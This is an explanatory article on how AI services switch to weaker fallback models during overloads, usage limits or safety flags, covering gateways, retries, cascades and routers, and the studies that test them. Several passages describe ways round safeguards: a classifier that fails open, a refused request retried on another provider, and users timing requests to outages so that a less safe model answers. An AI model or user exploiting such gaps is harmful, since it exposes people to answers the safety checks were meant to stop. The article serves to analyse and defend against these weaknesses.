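# Safety when AI services fall back to weaker models

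## What is a fallback model, and when is one used?

A fallback model is the AI model that answers a request when the primary model, the one a user or developer selected, does not. For example, subscribers to ChatGPT's $200-a-month Pro plan can use GPT-6 Pro, which OpenAI offers for difficult tasks and long-running work, up to a weekly limit. When a subscriber reaches that limit, ChatGPT automatically switches to GPT-5.6 Thinking, a model from the previous generation, at the Medium setting, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*.

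Operators use fallback models because capacity for large models is scarce and expensive, and because a somewhat worse answer usually serves a customer better than an error message. This is a problem for safety because developers test models one at a time. A system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's safety tests and safeguards, covers the model it names, so good results in the main model's card don't show how the fallback behaves.

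A developer can set up a fallback chain, an ordered list of substitute models that the software tries until one responds. This software is often a gateway, which sits between an application and several model providers and handles retries and fallback. A handoff is the point partway through a conversation or task where a new model takes over. A silent substitution occurs when a model other than the one named responds and nobody tells the user.

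### Five triggers

A model is overloaded when more requests arrive than its machines can serve. It tends to slow down before it stops, so operators watch for slowness. In a 2026 engineering post, the workplace messaging company Slack described how its system moves an AI feature to a different model when answers take too long to start, a provider throttles requests, or customer feedback worsens.

In an outage, the primary model does not answer at all. According to *Model Fallbacks*, by the gateway company OpenRouter, developers can send a list of models with each request, and OpenRouter passes the request to the next model on the list if the primary model's providers are down.

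A usage limit applies to a single account, so GPT-6 Pro still works for everyone else when one subscriber's allowance runs out. OpenAI changes these arrangements often. In the GPT-5.5 period, ChatGPT switched Plus users to a mini model after 160 messages in three hours, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*.

An operator can have reason to switch models even when nothing has failed. If the strong model costs many times more, sending easy requests to a weaker one saves money. A router picks one model before any model answers. A cascade tries a cheap model first and passes the request to a stronger one if the answer looks poor. ChatGPT used a kind of router in the GPT-5.5 period, when the Instant setting could send a complex request to the slower Thinking model. OpenAI described that choice in terms of difficulty, not price, but it also saves computation whenever the quick model is enough.

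The remaining trigger is a safety flag from a classifier, a separate automated check on requests or responses. When the classifier flags a request to the primary model, a weaker model answers instead. Anthropic offers this safety-triggered fallback to developers who use its Claude models.

The triggers differ in which requests they send to the fallback model. An outage redirects whatever requests arrive at the time. A usage limit affects heavy users, often deep into a long piece of work. A cost-saving router redirects requests that look easy, while a safety flag redirects those that a classifier labeled risky. A fallback model that behaves acceptably on average traffic could therefore do worse on the requests it actually receives.

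Systems differ in whether they treat refusals and service errors alike. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic's version switches models only when a classifier refuses a request, and it returns overload and rate-limit errors to the developer unchanged. OpenRouter's version can switch on any error by default, and it counts moderation flags as errors, along with downtime. A developer who lists fallback models there to handle outages therefore also chooses, perhaps without noticing, which model answers after a refusal.

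### Who decides

Model developers decide how fallback works in their own products. OpenAI, for example, sets ChatGPT's limits and picks the substitute model. It also picks the defaults. When it introduced GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October 2026, it warned in its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) that some paying users might see Terra at Medium instead of GPT-6.1 Sol at Light in the preset options.

Gateways can also decide when to fall back, but OpenRouter switches to a different model only if the developer has set that up, "because it changes which model answers". Several companies may host the same model, and if one host fails, OpenRouter automatically moves the request to another. Even a change of host can lower quality. OpenRouter suggests excluding some hosts, including those that serve an over-quantized copy, meaning one compressed so far that its quality suffers.

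The third party is the application developer. Slack's engineers, for example, use the company's own quality metrics to choose backup models for every AI feature.

In practice, several parties share the decision to use a fallback model. An application developer may list the fallback models months in advance, a gateway controls when the switch happens, and the model developer's classifier may trigger it. Each party may see only part of the path from the user's request to the answer. The user usually has the least control, although a ChatGPT subscriber who reaches the usage limit for one model can choose another or wait for the limit to reset.

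### The layers of a deployed model's safety

A safeguard is anything meant to prevent harmful behaviour. A commercial AI service has several kinds, only one of which is part of the model.

| Layer | What it does | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Shapes what the model refuses, how honestly it answers and how well it keeps to instructions | The model |
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions, which the operator writes and places ahead of the conversation | The service, though its effect depends on the model |
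| Classifiers | Flag or block requests and responses | The service, often with settings for each model |
| Account checks | Verify, restrict or suspend users | The service |
| Tool permissions | Limit the files, systems and actions within the model's reach | The service |
| Human review | Has people examine flagged conversations or approve risky actions | The service |

OpenAI says GPT-5.6's protections include training, real-time checks and monitoring. Higher-risk requests in biology and cybersecurity may be refused or checked further. OpenAI can also temporarily restrict an account, and administrators of business workspaces can control which models their members use.

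Switching models always replaces the training layer, because the effects of training are stored in the model's weights, the numbers that make up the network. The service layers can stay in place, but only if someone has also connected them to the fallback path. Classifiers run outside the model, but Anthropic sets safeguards for each model according to its capabilities, so a different model may come with different checks. The fallback model can also receive exactly the same system prompt but follow it less closely.

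Classifiers can also break down on their own. If a check is unavailable, a service can fail closed, meaning it stops, or fail open, meaning it continues without the check. An operator who cares mainly about uptime will lean towards failing open.

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that a model's strong benchmark results do not establish that the system around it behaves correctly. They write about vehicles and drones, but the warning also applies to a chat service whose model can change between messages.

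### Where graceful degradation comes from

Graceful degradation is the engineering term for keeping a service running at reduced quality when part of it fails or is overloaded. The practice is much older than language models. In the 1960s, the US Federal Aviation Administration wanted computers for air traffic control that would run around the clock. IBM responded with the 9020, which had several processors under one control program. *An application-oriented multiprocessing system* (Keeley, 1967) describes how a diagnostic program identified a malfunctioning element, after which the system moved that element into a separate maintenance group and reconfigured itself to run without it.

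Later researchers considered what a degraded system must still do for its users. Shelton and Koopman (2002), in *Using Architectural Properties to Model System-Wide Graceful Degradation*, say the system should shed non-critical features and preserve the critical ones. Herlihy and Wing (1991), in *Specifying graceful degradation*, had already formalised the idea. Their method arranges specifications in a lattice, from strict to loose. While conditions are good, the program must meet its preferred specification. When a site crashes or a network splits, it may drop to a weaker specification, also written in advance, which permits behaviour that is "undesired but tolerated".

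Web companies apply the same thinking to heavy load. Google's *Handling Overload* recommends redirecting requests where possible, serving degraded results where necessary, and returning errors only when all else fails. A degraded search might cover a small part of the candidate pages or use a slightly outdated local copy of results. According to Google Cloud's *Design for graceful degradation*, Google Search favours higher-ranked pages under heavy load, which may make the results less accurate, and recomputes them when the load drops.

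These designs let engineers choose what gets worse. Results become staler or less complete, while the rest of the service stays the same. An operator who swaps one language model for another cannot limit the change to non-critical functions, because knowledge, reasoning, refusals and instruction-following all depend on the same weights. They all change at once, and the operator can find out how much only by testing.

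### The Simplex architecture

Engineers have a stricter tradition of fallbacks for dangerous machinery. Computer scientist Lui Sha set it out in the 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, after earlier work on how to upgrade industrial systems safely (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*). *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) lists the three parts of the Simplex architecture: a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that decides which of them is in charge. Crenshaw (2008) described the architecture as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

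*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with sorting. Suppose an engineer can prove that Bubble Sort, a slow and simple program, sorts correctly, but cannot prove the same of a much faster program. The engineer runs the fast program inside a wrapper that prevents it from adding, deleting or altering any item, then checks that the output is in order, which takes little time. If the check fails or a timer runs out, Bubble Sort sorts the list instead, so the final list is correct however badly the fast program performs.

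Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777 airliner. Its normal flight controller is new, sophisticated software, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, backed by more than 25 years of service. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary controller can stabilise, so the monitor has to switch to the secondary controller while that controller can still recover the aircraft. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of lecture slides on Sha's article, Foo compares a late switch to braking a car just before it hits the wall.

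Sha's article also contains a small mathematical model of why the backup should be simple. The probability that a component runs for time *t* without failing is

R(t) = e^(−kCt/E)

where *C* is the component's complexity, *E* the effort that went into developing it and *k* a constant. Take *k*, *t* and *C* as 1 and *E* as 10, and reliability is about 0.90. Now split the same effort among three teams, have each write its own version, and let a majority vote decide. Reliability falls to about 0.83, even if the versions fail independently, because each team had a third of the effort. A component one tenth as complex that receives the full effort reaches 0.99. Sha concluded that reliability depends less on having many alternatives than on having one simple, dependable core.

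An AI fallback chain resembles this design but lacks the simple, reliable backup that makes it work. The fallback model is in one sense simpler, since it is usually smaller or cheaper, but the failure rate in Sha's model depends on complexity divided by effort. A component half as complex as the primary, with a tenth of the effort behind it, would fail five times as often. The formula describes software bugs and doesn't estimate failure rates for language models, but it shows why simplicity alone doesn't make a component reliable. A smaller language model also isn't simple in Sha's sense. He measures the complexity of software by the number of states that someone would have to check, and counts it as zero once a formal proof covers them. Even a small language model has far too many possible inputs to check.

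Sample code in OpenRouter's documentation uses MythoMax L2 13B, a hobbyist's model with 13 billion parameters, as the fallback for Anthropic's latest Claude Sonnet. This is only an example, but no engineer would choose MythoMax as the verified backup in a Simplex pair.

When engineers apply Simplex to AI, they use the learned model as the primary component. *GURU* (2026), a design for automating mission-critical engineering, uses learned agents for the high-performance work, validated conventional algorithms as the backup, and a rules engine to choose between them. Zheng and colleagues likewise back up a learned controller with a verified safe one. In a fallback chain, however, both the primary and the backup are learned models.

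Two other conditions that Sha set are hard to meet. A Simplex monitor switches because it detects danger, while most AI fallbacks happen because a server is busy or an allowance has run out. Only fallbacks triggered by a safety flag resemble Simplex in this respect. Sha also required that faults in the complex component be unable to corrupt the simple one, but a fallback model that takes over mid-chat normally reads what the primary model wrote.

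A fallback model compares better with the 747's control laws when it is a recent former flagship. GPT-5.6 was developed as a leading model and has its own safeguards, so it is closer to those control laws than a small budget model would be. But it has been in service for months rather than 25 years, and no one has proved anything about its behaviour.

### What can drop at a switch

The most obvious loss is capability. The fallback model may reason less well, know less or lose track of long tasks. This can make the system less safe, for example if someone relies on a wrong answer about a medicine, but it can also make it safer. Anthropic uses a less capable model as the fallback for flagged requests because it can give less help with an attack, and so may answer some requests that a stronger model should not.

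Safety behaviour is separate from capability. It covers whether the model refuses harmful requests, resists manipulation, admits uncertainty and stays within its instructions. It can get worse while capability barely changes, or hold steady while capability falls, so a test of one is weak evidence about the other.

Users may not know which model answered, even when the substitute is just as good. Slack presents this as a benefit, saying its customers get their results "without ever knowing a complex failover had occurred behind the scenes". Anthropic and OpenRouter both return the model's name to the developer's software, but users see it only if the developer chooses to show it. If the developer doesn't, someone who has learned how far to trust GPT-6 Pro will trust its replacement to the same extent.

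## What happens to requests when the main model is overloaded or down?

A gateway usually tries the primary model several times before it sends a request to a fallback model. Gateways follow much the same order of steps, though their settings differ. *Fallbacks (Provider Failover)*, from the documentation for the open-source gateway LiteLLM, includes a sample configuration with a number for each step.

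### From the first error to the fallback answer

The gateway sends the request to the primary model. If the provider is overloaded or broken, it may return an error code. Code 429 means too many requests, codes from 500 upwards mean a server fault, and Anthropic uses 529 for an overloaded service. Sometimes the provider returns nothing, so the gateway also needs a timeout, which is 10 seconds in LiteLLM's sample. Providers label the same problem differently, so Slack had to write software that treats one cloud's "Rate Limit Exceeded" and another's "Throttling Exception" as the same event.

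The gateway then tries the same model again, in case the fault was brief. LiteLLM's sample allows three retries. Carefully designed systems wait longer after each failure, for example one second, then two, then four, a pattern called exponential backoff. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, retries up to 10 times this way. Retries keep the user on the chosen model, but they take time. Four attempts of 10 seconds each take 40 seconds, not counting the waits between them, so an application that gives up after 30 seconds would never reach the fallback model.

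A circuit breaker spares later requests this delay. It counts recent failures and stops sending traffic to the failing model once they pass a threshold. In LiteLLM's sample, a deployment (one hosted copy of a model) that fails more than three calls within 30 seconds gets no traffic for the next 30 seconds. The breaker that Slack described in May 2026 also reacts to slowness. It can trip when server errors jump or when the p90 latency, the time within which nine in ten requests finish, crosses a limit. Slack's engineers consider a model that is up but slow to be broken, so a model can lose its traffic while all its answers are still good. The limit Slack sets for slowness therefore partly determines how many people get the fallback model.

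Once the gateway stops trying a deployment, it chooses another. OpenRouter tries other hosts of the same model before it tries the next model on the developer's list. If the last model also fails, the application gets the error. Agentforce, Salesforce's AI agent product, fails over to an equivalent model on Microsoft's Azure cloud. An operator who can switch to another copy of the same model, or to a nearly identical one, avoids most of the safety problem.

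A failure in the middle of an answer is harder to recover from. If Claude Code has already received a complete instruction to run a tool, it keeps the finished parts of the answer and continues from there instead of resending the request, which might run the tool twice.

### Returning to the primary model

Sending all the traffic back to a recovering primary model at once could make it fail again. Slack's breaker therefore lets a small number of requests through first. If these succeed, it gradually lets more through until the model has its full traffic back.

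Some AI agents follow simpler rules. Nous Research's *Fallback Providers* describes agent software that stops using a rate-limited primary model until the reset time its provider has stated. If the provider states none, the software waits 60 seconds and lengthens the wait after further failures, up to four hours. A long wait protects a struggling provider, but it can also keep users on the weaker model well after the primary has recovered. With an optional setting, the agent waits for the primary instead of switching if the interruption will be short, such as two minutes or less. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, uses a fallback model for one turn only and starts the next turn with the primary.

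### How developers' policies differ

Developers turn on Anthropic's fallback with a parameter called "fallbacks", which covers classifier refusals but not overload. OpenRouter accepts a parameter with the same name and format, but its version also covers rate limits and downtime. A developer who moves an application between the services can therefore keep the same line of code and end up with a different safety policy.

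By default, when Claude Code's retries run out, it shows an overload message and suggests switching models by hand, since Anthropic tracks capacity separately for each model. Users can set up an automatic switch instead, according to Classmethod's *I investigated the fallback model settings (fallbackModel) in Claude Code*. Digital Applied (2026) reports that users can set up to three fallback models, which Claude Code tries in order.

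Usage limits can cause a switch even when nothing is overloaded. ChatGPT, for example, automatically moves users who reach a limit from GPT-6 Pro to GPT-5.6 Thinking, or from GPT-5.5 to its mini version. On the Pro plan, however, OpenAI says some models become unavailable when the allowance runs out, rather than being replaced by another model. Free users' limits can vary with system conditions, so they may reach them sooner when demand is heavy.

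An earlier version of Anthropic's *Available models* said that Claude Code would automatically move some Max plan subscribers from Opus to the smaller Sonnet model at a usage threshold. According to Anthropic, users on Enterprise seats who reach a limit now get a message with the reset time and can choose a lighter model themselves. When Fable, the most capable model in Claude Code, starts to cost extra, a prompt asks the user to approve the charge, according to Anthropic's *Model configuration*. A user who dismisses the prompt mid-session continues on the default model. If nobody answers within five minutes in a background session, Claude Code ends the turn without sending the request.

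OpenClaw has the clearest rule for respecting a user's choice of model. If the user explicitly selected a model and it fails, OpenClaw reports the failure instead of switching to an unrelated model. This suits tasks where the choice of model matters, such as one the user has tested only on that model. But for a customer asking when a shop opens, an answer from a weaker model is probably better than an error.

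Some operators switch to a fallback manually. GitLab's *AI Gateway* gives engineers a procedure for changing providers during an incident. A normal configuration change takes 30 to 60 minutes to go live, so GitLab added a faster override. Manual switching leaves users without service for longer than automatic switching, but it lets someone consider whether the substitute is suitable.

### When retries overwhelm the fallback model

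When a popular model fails, all its traffic may arrive at the fallback model within seconds. Pandey and Singh (2026) ran into this problem in *ContinuityBench* while testing a gateway with 100 simultaneous conversations. Their fallback was Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, on a free plan that allowed 15 requests a minute.

The fallback accepted a few requests and rejected the rest. The software retried each rejected request exactly two seconds later, so the rejected requests kept arriving together. At that pace, 100 clients can send about 3,000 requests a minute, or 200 times the limit. This pattern, which engineers call a retry storm, kept the fallback model unavailable, and the volume of connection attempts eventually crashed the gateway.

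Pandey and Singh replaced the fixed wait with exponential backoff and jitter, a random delay that stops clients from returning in step. The new wait, in seconds, was

wait = min(30, 2^a + u)

where *a* is the number of the attempt, counted from zero, and *u* is a random number between 0 and 1. The first wait lasts between one and two seconds and the fifth between 16 and 17.

They conclude that this method is both necessary and sufficient to prevent the storm. Their experiment doesn't show that it is sufficient, because they also replaced Gemini with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the final run. With a limit of 15 requests a minute, serving 100 requests would take almost seven minutes. The formula's five waits add up to 36 seconds at most, so most requests would still have run out of retries. Backoff can stop a gateway from crashing, but the fallback model still needs enough capacity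 for the traffic.

The authors work at Metriqual, a company that sells a gateway, so their main result deserves a close look. In 750 simulated failures, their system preserved a fact from earlier in the conversation 99.2% of the time, while a baseline meant to represent existing gateways never did. But they built the baseline to forward only the user's last message. By their own account, the usual chat format includes the whole conversation in every request, and LiteLLM forwards the identical request when a provider fails. An ordinary gateway should preserve the history too. The retry storm is more convincing evidence because the authors were reporting a failure of their own system, and engineers already knew the problem from other kinds of software.

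An early version of the test software had another fault that appeared only under load. It worked almost perfectly with five simultaneous conversations, but with 100 it mixed up the histories and sent the fallback model fragments of other conversations. The share of correct answers fell to about 28%. The conversations were synthetic, but in a real service the same fault could reveal one customer's messages to another.

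A retry storm can also push requests further down the fallback chain. If the second model has no capacity left, the third one answers, and the operator may have tested that model the least.

### When the safety classifiers are overloaded

Classifiers also need computing capacity, and they are likely to be busiest when the models are. If a service checks every attempt, a request with three retries needs up to four checks. An operator therefore has to decide in advance whether to block a request (fail closed) or let it through unchecked (fail open) when a classifier times out.

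According to Anthropic, if a safety classifier declines a request and the fallback model is overloaded, the API skips the fallback and returns the refusal, so the shortage of capacity doesn't weaken the check. Claude Code is similarly strict when organisations install their own checks on model switches, and it refuses a switch if it can't determine which checks apply. It also has an error message for when its auto mode, which relies on a classifier model, can't determine whether an action is safe.

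Gateways often favor sending requests over blocking them, because their purpose is to keep traffic moving. If every deployment looks unhealthy, LiteLLM ignores its health checks and keeps sending requests. This does little harm, since the likely result is another error. The same rule applied to a safety classifier would let unchecked requests reach the model.

A provider that fails closed can't guarantee that the whole chain will. Suppose its classifier crashes and it blocks the request by returning a server error. OpenRouter can switch models after any error, so the user might then get an answer from another company's model, with different checks or none.

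Claude Code has an optional feature that lets organisations run their own policy check on requests. Before version 2.1.239, Claude Code could re-send a request that the check had denied, including to a fallback model. Anthropic ended this because a denial is based on the request's content, which stays the same whichever model receives it.

### What uptime figures hide

Operators commonly judge a fallback system by its uptime, the share of requests or time for which the service works. Assembled's *Your LLM provider will go down, but you don’t have to* reports 99.97% "effective uptime" for the company's AI responses, despite several provider outages. That figure counts an answer from a fallback model as a success. Assembled also says it uses its fallback providers too rarely to need a full human evaluation of its prompts on them. As a result, the company knows least about the answers its customers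 get during an outage.

In *CascadeLedger*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how far answer quality can fall without showing up in an uptime figure. They tested cascades of two small Qwen models, with 0.8 billion and 2 billion parameters, on 1,319 maths word problems. They compared five policies for deciding when to use the larger model, then made that model unavailable. The system still answered more than 99% of the questions under every policy, but the best policy's score fell from about 0.72 to 0.66.

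Other common measurements looked better during the simulated outage. Under the slowest policy in each condition, 95% of requests finished within 172 milliseconds normally and within 122 milliseconds when the larger model was unavailable. The highest average cost per request fell by almost two thirds. An operator who watched only coverage, speed and spending could have concluded that the system had improved.

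The average score also understates the effect on requests that needed the larger model. When the cascade called for the larger model but couldn't get it, the answer it returned was correct 54% of the time, compared with 73% for answers from the larger model. Easy questions, which the small model handled alone, were unaffected and kept the average higher.

The experiment measured arithmetic on very small models, so an operator can't use it to estimate how much safety a commercial service would lose. Its lesson about measurement applies more widely, because a harmful answer also counts as a response. Hu and colleagues also tested incomplete logs by deleting the records of failed calls and keeping the final answers. Summary statistics revealed none of the deletions, but the deletions changed how the policies ranked.

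Averages can hide a drop in safety in the same way. Take a hypothetical service in which 0.65% of answers are harmful in normal conditions and 2% are harmful during outages, when a weaker model answers. Outages fill 1% of the month, and traffic is steady. The monthly rate is then

0.99 × 0.65% + 0.01 × 2% ≈ 0.66%

The average barely changes, although the rate of harmful answers during outages is three times as high. With a million requests a month, the fallback model would give about 200 harmful answers during outages, compared with 65 from the primary model. Real overloads tend to happen at busy times, so the affected share of requests could be larger than 1%.

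Random checks would probably miss the difference too. A reviewer who read 10,000 answers from the month would find about 100 from outages, and around two of those would be harmful. At the normal rate, the reviewer would expect between zero and one harmful answer in those 100, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

Keeping a service up may justify 135 extra harmful answers in a million if those errors are accidental. That figure is less reassuring if people can choose when to ask, because someone seeking harmful help could wait for an outage or use up their allowance to reach the weaker model.

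An operator can find the hidden rise by calculating the harm rate separately for each model that answered. Operators who use LiteLLM can sort the answers with its spending logs, which already include the model that the application requested, the model that responded and the number of fallback attempts.

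## How do cascades and routers decide which model answers?

Cascades and routers send some requests to a weaker model even when the stronger one is working normally. Both compare a score with a threshold that the operator sets. A cascade scores the weaker model's answer, while a router scores the request. The operator can send more requests to the weaker model just by moving the threshold.

### How a cascade works

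*FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) introduced the cascade for commercial language models, whose prices could differ by a factor of a hundred. In this system, a separate scoring model estimates how good the cheap model's answer is. If the score falls below a set threshold, the system escalates, passing the request to the next model on its list. According to *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026), the scorer is a small trained language model, and an optimiser chooses the order of the models and the threshold at each step.

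With two models, the average cost of a request is

C = c_w + e × c_s

where *c_w* is the cost of a call to the weak model, *c_s* the cost of a call to the strong one, and *e* the share of requests that the cascade escalates. The formula leaves out the scorer, which costs little. Since the cascade pays for both models whenever it escalates, it saves money only while *e* is below 1 − c_w/c_s. If the strong model costs ten times as much as the weak one, that limit is 90%.

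Chen and colleagues report that FrugalGPT matched the best single model at up to 98% lower cost. On one benchmark, HEADLINES, it matched GPT-4 at 80% lower cost.

*Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) reviews later cascades, many of which replace the trained scorer. AutoMix has the weak model check its own answer. Agreement-Based Cascading collects several answers and escalates when they disagree. Any cascade becomes expensive when requests are hard, because the small model fails often and each failure leads to a full call to the large one. An operator on a fixed budget therefore has a reason to escalate less as requests get harder.

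AI agents can use the same rule to save time. In a design from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a small model picks the agent's next tool in about 30 milliseconds, and the program calls a large model only if the small one's confidence is below a threshold, set at 0.65 in the sample code. A large model takes about half a second per choice, or 10 seconds over a 20-step task.

### The same cascade under load

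In a hypothetical cascade, the weak model costs 1 unit per request and gets 20% of requests wrong, while the strong model costs 10 units and gets 5% wrong. When the strong model is busy, the operator lowers the score an answer needs to be accepted, so the cascade escalates fewer requests and catches fewer of the weak model's errors.

| | Normal conditions | Under load |
|---|---|---|
| Requests escalated | 30% | 10% |
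| Share of the weak model's errors caught | 75% | 40% |
| Weak model's errors that reach users | 5% | 12% |
| Strong model's errors that reach users | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Total errors | 6.5% | 12.5% |
| Average cost per request | 4 | 2 |

The total error rate is

E = p_w × (1 − r) + e × p_s

where *p_w* and *p_s* are the two models' error rates and *r* is the share of the weak model's errors that the cascade catches. In normal conditions this gives 0.20 × 0.25 + 0.30 × 0.05, or 6.5%. Under load it gives 0.20 × 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.05, or 12.5%. The formula assumes that the strong model does as well on escalated requests as on others. These are probably harder than average, so the real totals would be somewhat higher.

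Errors nearly double in this example even though nothing has failed. Every request still gets an answer, and the bill halves. The scorer even seems to improve, because the share of escalated requests that need the strong model rises from half (15 of every 30) in normal conditions to 80% (8 of every 10) under load. To notice the problem, the operator would have to check the answers that the cascade did not escalate.

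### How a router works

A router avoids paying for a weak answer that it then throws away, but it has to decide with less information. Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025), in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, write the general aim as choosing the routing rule *R* that maximises

λ × Q(R) − C(R)

where *Q* is the quality of the answers, *C* is their cost, and *λ* sets how much quality matters relative to cost.

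*RouteLLM* (2024) introduced a widely used way to predict quality from people's preferences. Its training data included 80,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two models' answers, and 120,000 synthetic examples. From these the router learns to estimate the probability that the strong model's answer would win. It sends request *q* to the strong model if

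P(strong model wins | q) ≥ α

and to the weak model otherwise. Raising the threshold *α* saves money. If the router sends a share *f* of requests to the strong model, the average cost is

C = (1 − f) × c_w + f × c_s

At the example's prices, if 30% of requests go to the strong model, a router costs 3.7 units per request and the cascade costs 4.

Later routers choose among many models. Some, such as R2-Router, also decide how long the answer may be (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing*).

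### ChatGPT's router

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it placed a router in front of a fast model and a slower reasoning model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, the router chose between them based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools it needed, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on signals that included users' switches between models, their preferences among responses, and measured correctness, none of which measures harm.

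OpenAI has since withdrawn much of this automatic routing. In December 2025, The Decoder reported that OpenAI had removed the router for free users and $5 subscribers, who would get the fast model by default. By March 2026, users who wanted automatic switching had to turn it on under a "Configure" menu, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI overhauls ChatGPT's model selection*.

As of late November 2026, Plus and Pro subscribers on the web choose a thinking level themselves. In business workspaces, ChatGPT can still add reasoning automatically when the fast Instant setting is selected, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits*, though users can adjust this. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits* says Instant no longer moves to a higher level automatically, except in workspaces set up for specialised medical routing. When a user selects GPT-6, GPT-6 Sol answers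 at every level from Instant to Extra High, so automatic reasoning changes how long the model thinks but not its weights, and so not its safety training.

OpenAI has also routed messages for safety. In September 2025, ChatGPT's head, Nick Turley, announced a test in which sensitive or emotional messages could go to a reasoning model designed to handle them with extra care. The announcement, quoted in Willison (2025), says the switch is temporary and applies to one message at a time. OpenAI says its legacy models may still route requests for safety. Unlike OpenAI's router, Anthropic's safety-triggered fallback sends flagged requests to a less capable model.

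### Why answer quality need not track harm

A router trained on answer quality predicts whether the strong model would give a noticeably better answer. A harmful request can be short and simple, so the router may classify it as easy. If both models refuse the request, people comparing the answers have little reason to prefer either, and the router may learn to send similar requests to the weaker model. This is dangerous if the weaker model refuses less reliably.

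Cascades can make a similar mistake if the scorer checks only whether an answer is complete and accurate. It would give harmful instructions a high score and let them through. It might also score a proper refusal as a poor answer and escalate the request.

Kassem and colleagues tested where routers send harmful requests. They paired GPT-4o with the much weaker Mistral-7B and used 50 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark. Their main router, one of the RouteLLM designs, sent all the simple arithmetic questions to GPT-4o but only 4% of the harmful requests. A second design sent 8% of the harmful requests to GPT-4o, and a third sent 48%, about the same as random choice. They also tested two commercial routers from Amazon, each choosing between models from a single developer. The router for Anthropic's models sent 10% of the harmful requests to the stronger model, and the router for Meta's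 models sent 69%.

Mistral-7B complied with every harmful request, while GPT-4o refused all of those that came without a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. If the main router sent 4% of these plain requests to GPT-4o, about 96% would have received harmful answers, compared with about half if a coin flip had chosen the model.

These models are old, and Mistral-7B was unusually easy to misuse, so the gap between models is probably smaller in current services. The harm from a bad routing decision depends on how differently the two models behave. Still, the experiment shows that a router can save money as intended while sending harmful requests to the model least likely to refuse them.

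### Adding severity and security to the score

Operators can try to fix this by including harm in the score. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose adding the expected cost of failures to the cost of running the system:

C = C_inference + C_retry + C_review + Σ p_k × L_k

Here *p_k* is the probability of a type of failure, such as a refund issued in error, and *L_k* is the damage it does. The operator subtracts this total from the value of the correct answers and chooses the system with the highest net value.

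Applying this to the cascade above shows when the saving under load is worthwhile. Suppose every error costs *L* units, ignoring retries and human review. The expected cost per request is then 4 + 0.065*L* in normal conditions and 2 + 0.125*L* under load. The two are equal when *L* is about 33. If an average error costs more than about 33 calls to the weak model, the cheaper setting loses money overall. If *L* is above 400, the operator would do better to send every request to the strong model.

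For some failures, such as a severe clinical error, Abbas and colleagues set a maximum probability instead of a price. The system must stay below that limit, however much money it saves. They also want routers to consider both how likely a failure is and how bad it would be. A router might send a request to rewrite a meeting note to the weak model but require extra checks before the system takes an action on a customer's account. If evidence conflicts or a check finds a problem after the weak model has answered, the system should still be able to escalate.

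The RADE paper illustrates its framework with five kinds of deployment rather than an experiment. To use the framework, an operator needs estimates of *p_k* for each model and type of request, and rare, severe failures are the hardest to estimate.

Zhang and colleagues built and tested a router, SCRouter, that predicts two scores for each possible answer. Utility measures whether the answer is correct and useful. Security measures whether the model refuses a harmful request or resists malicious instructions. A small classifier estimates the probability *w* that the request is security-sensitive, and the router combines the scores as

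Q = (1 − w) × utility + w × security

It then picks the option with the highest value of (1 − μ) × Q − μ × C, where *C* is the expected cost and *μ* is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much cost matters.

The study tested 12 models with 12 settings for answer length on 38,869 requests. The best models for utility were often not the best for security. Foundation-Sec-8B ranked first for security but ninth for utility, while Qwen3.5-27B ranked fourth for utility and ninth for security. The best length for security could also differ from the best length for utility. One coding model did best on security with a limit of 120 tokens (short pieces of text), but its utility kept rising until about 4,000.

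A router scores 0 if it does no better than choosing at random and 100 if it makes the best choice for every request. On security requests, SCRouter scored 72, compared with 39 for R2-Router, the best of the older routers overall. On security requests from unfamiliar datasets, a medium-sized version of SCRouter scored about 50 and R2-Router scored 0.3. Several older routers scored below zero, so choosing at random would have been safer.

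### Does routing on safety reduce harm?

An operator who wants less harm could simply use the safest model for everything. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, found that whether a safety router does better than that depends on how the researcher picks the "safest model".

The researchers reanalysed published test results. The main set, HELM Safety, contains answers from 44 models to 393 harmful requests in seven categories. They counted an answer as harmful if either of two AI judges rated it harmful. They also used AgentDojo, which tests whether AI agents obey malicious instructions hidden in the data they read, and other collections of harmful requests and attacks on agents. Their router predicted how likely each model was to respond harmfully and chose the one with the lowest predicted risk.

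They compared this router with two single-model baselines. The honest baseline is the model that did the least harm on the training data, so an operator could actually choose it. The hindsight baseline is the model that did the least harm on the test data, which nobody can know in advance. They say one major routing benchmark uses this kind of hindsight.

Bhatti and Vaddina trained the router on some categories of request and tested it on others to imitate new kinds of misuse. Researchers call this kind of change between training and use a distribution shift. The table shows the share of HELM requests that received harmful answers in this test.

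| Models available | Hindsight baseline | Honest baseline | Router |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7% | 23.0% | 22.3% |
| 3 | 12.8% | 19.5% | 18.1% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 16.2% | 13.9% |
| 44 | 0.0% | 11.3% | 8.2% |

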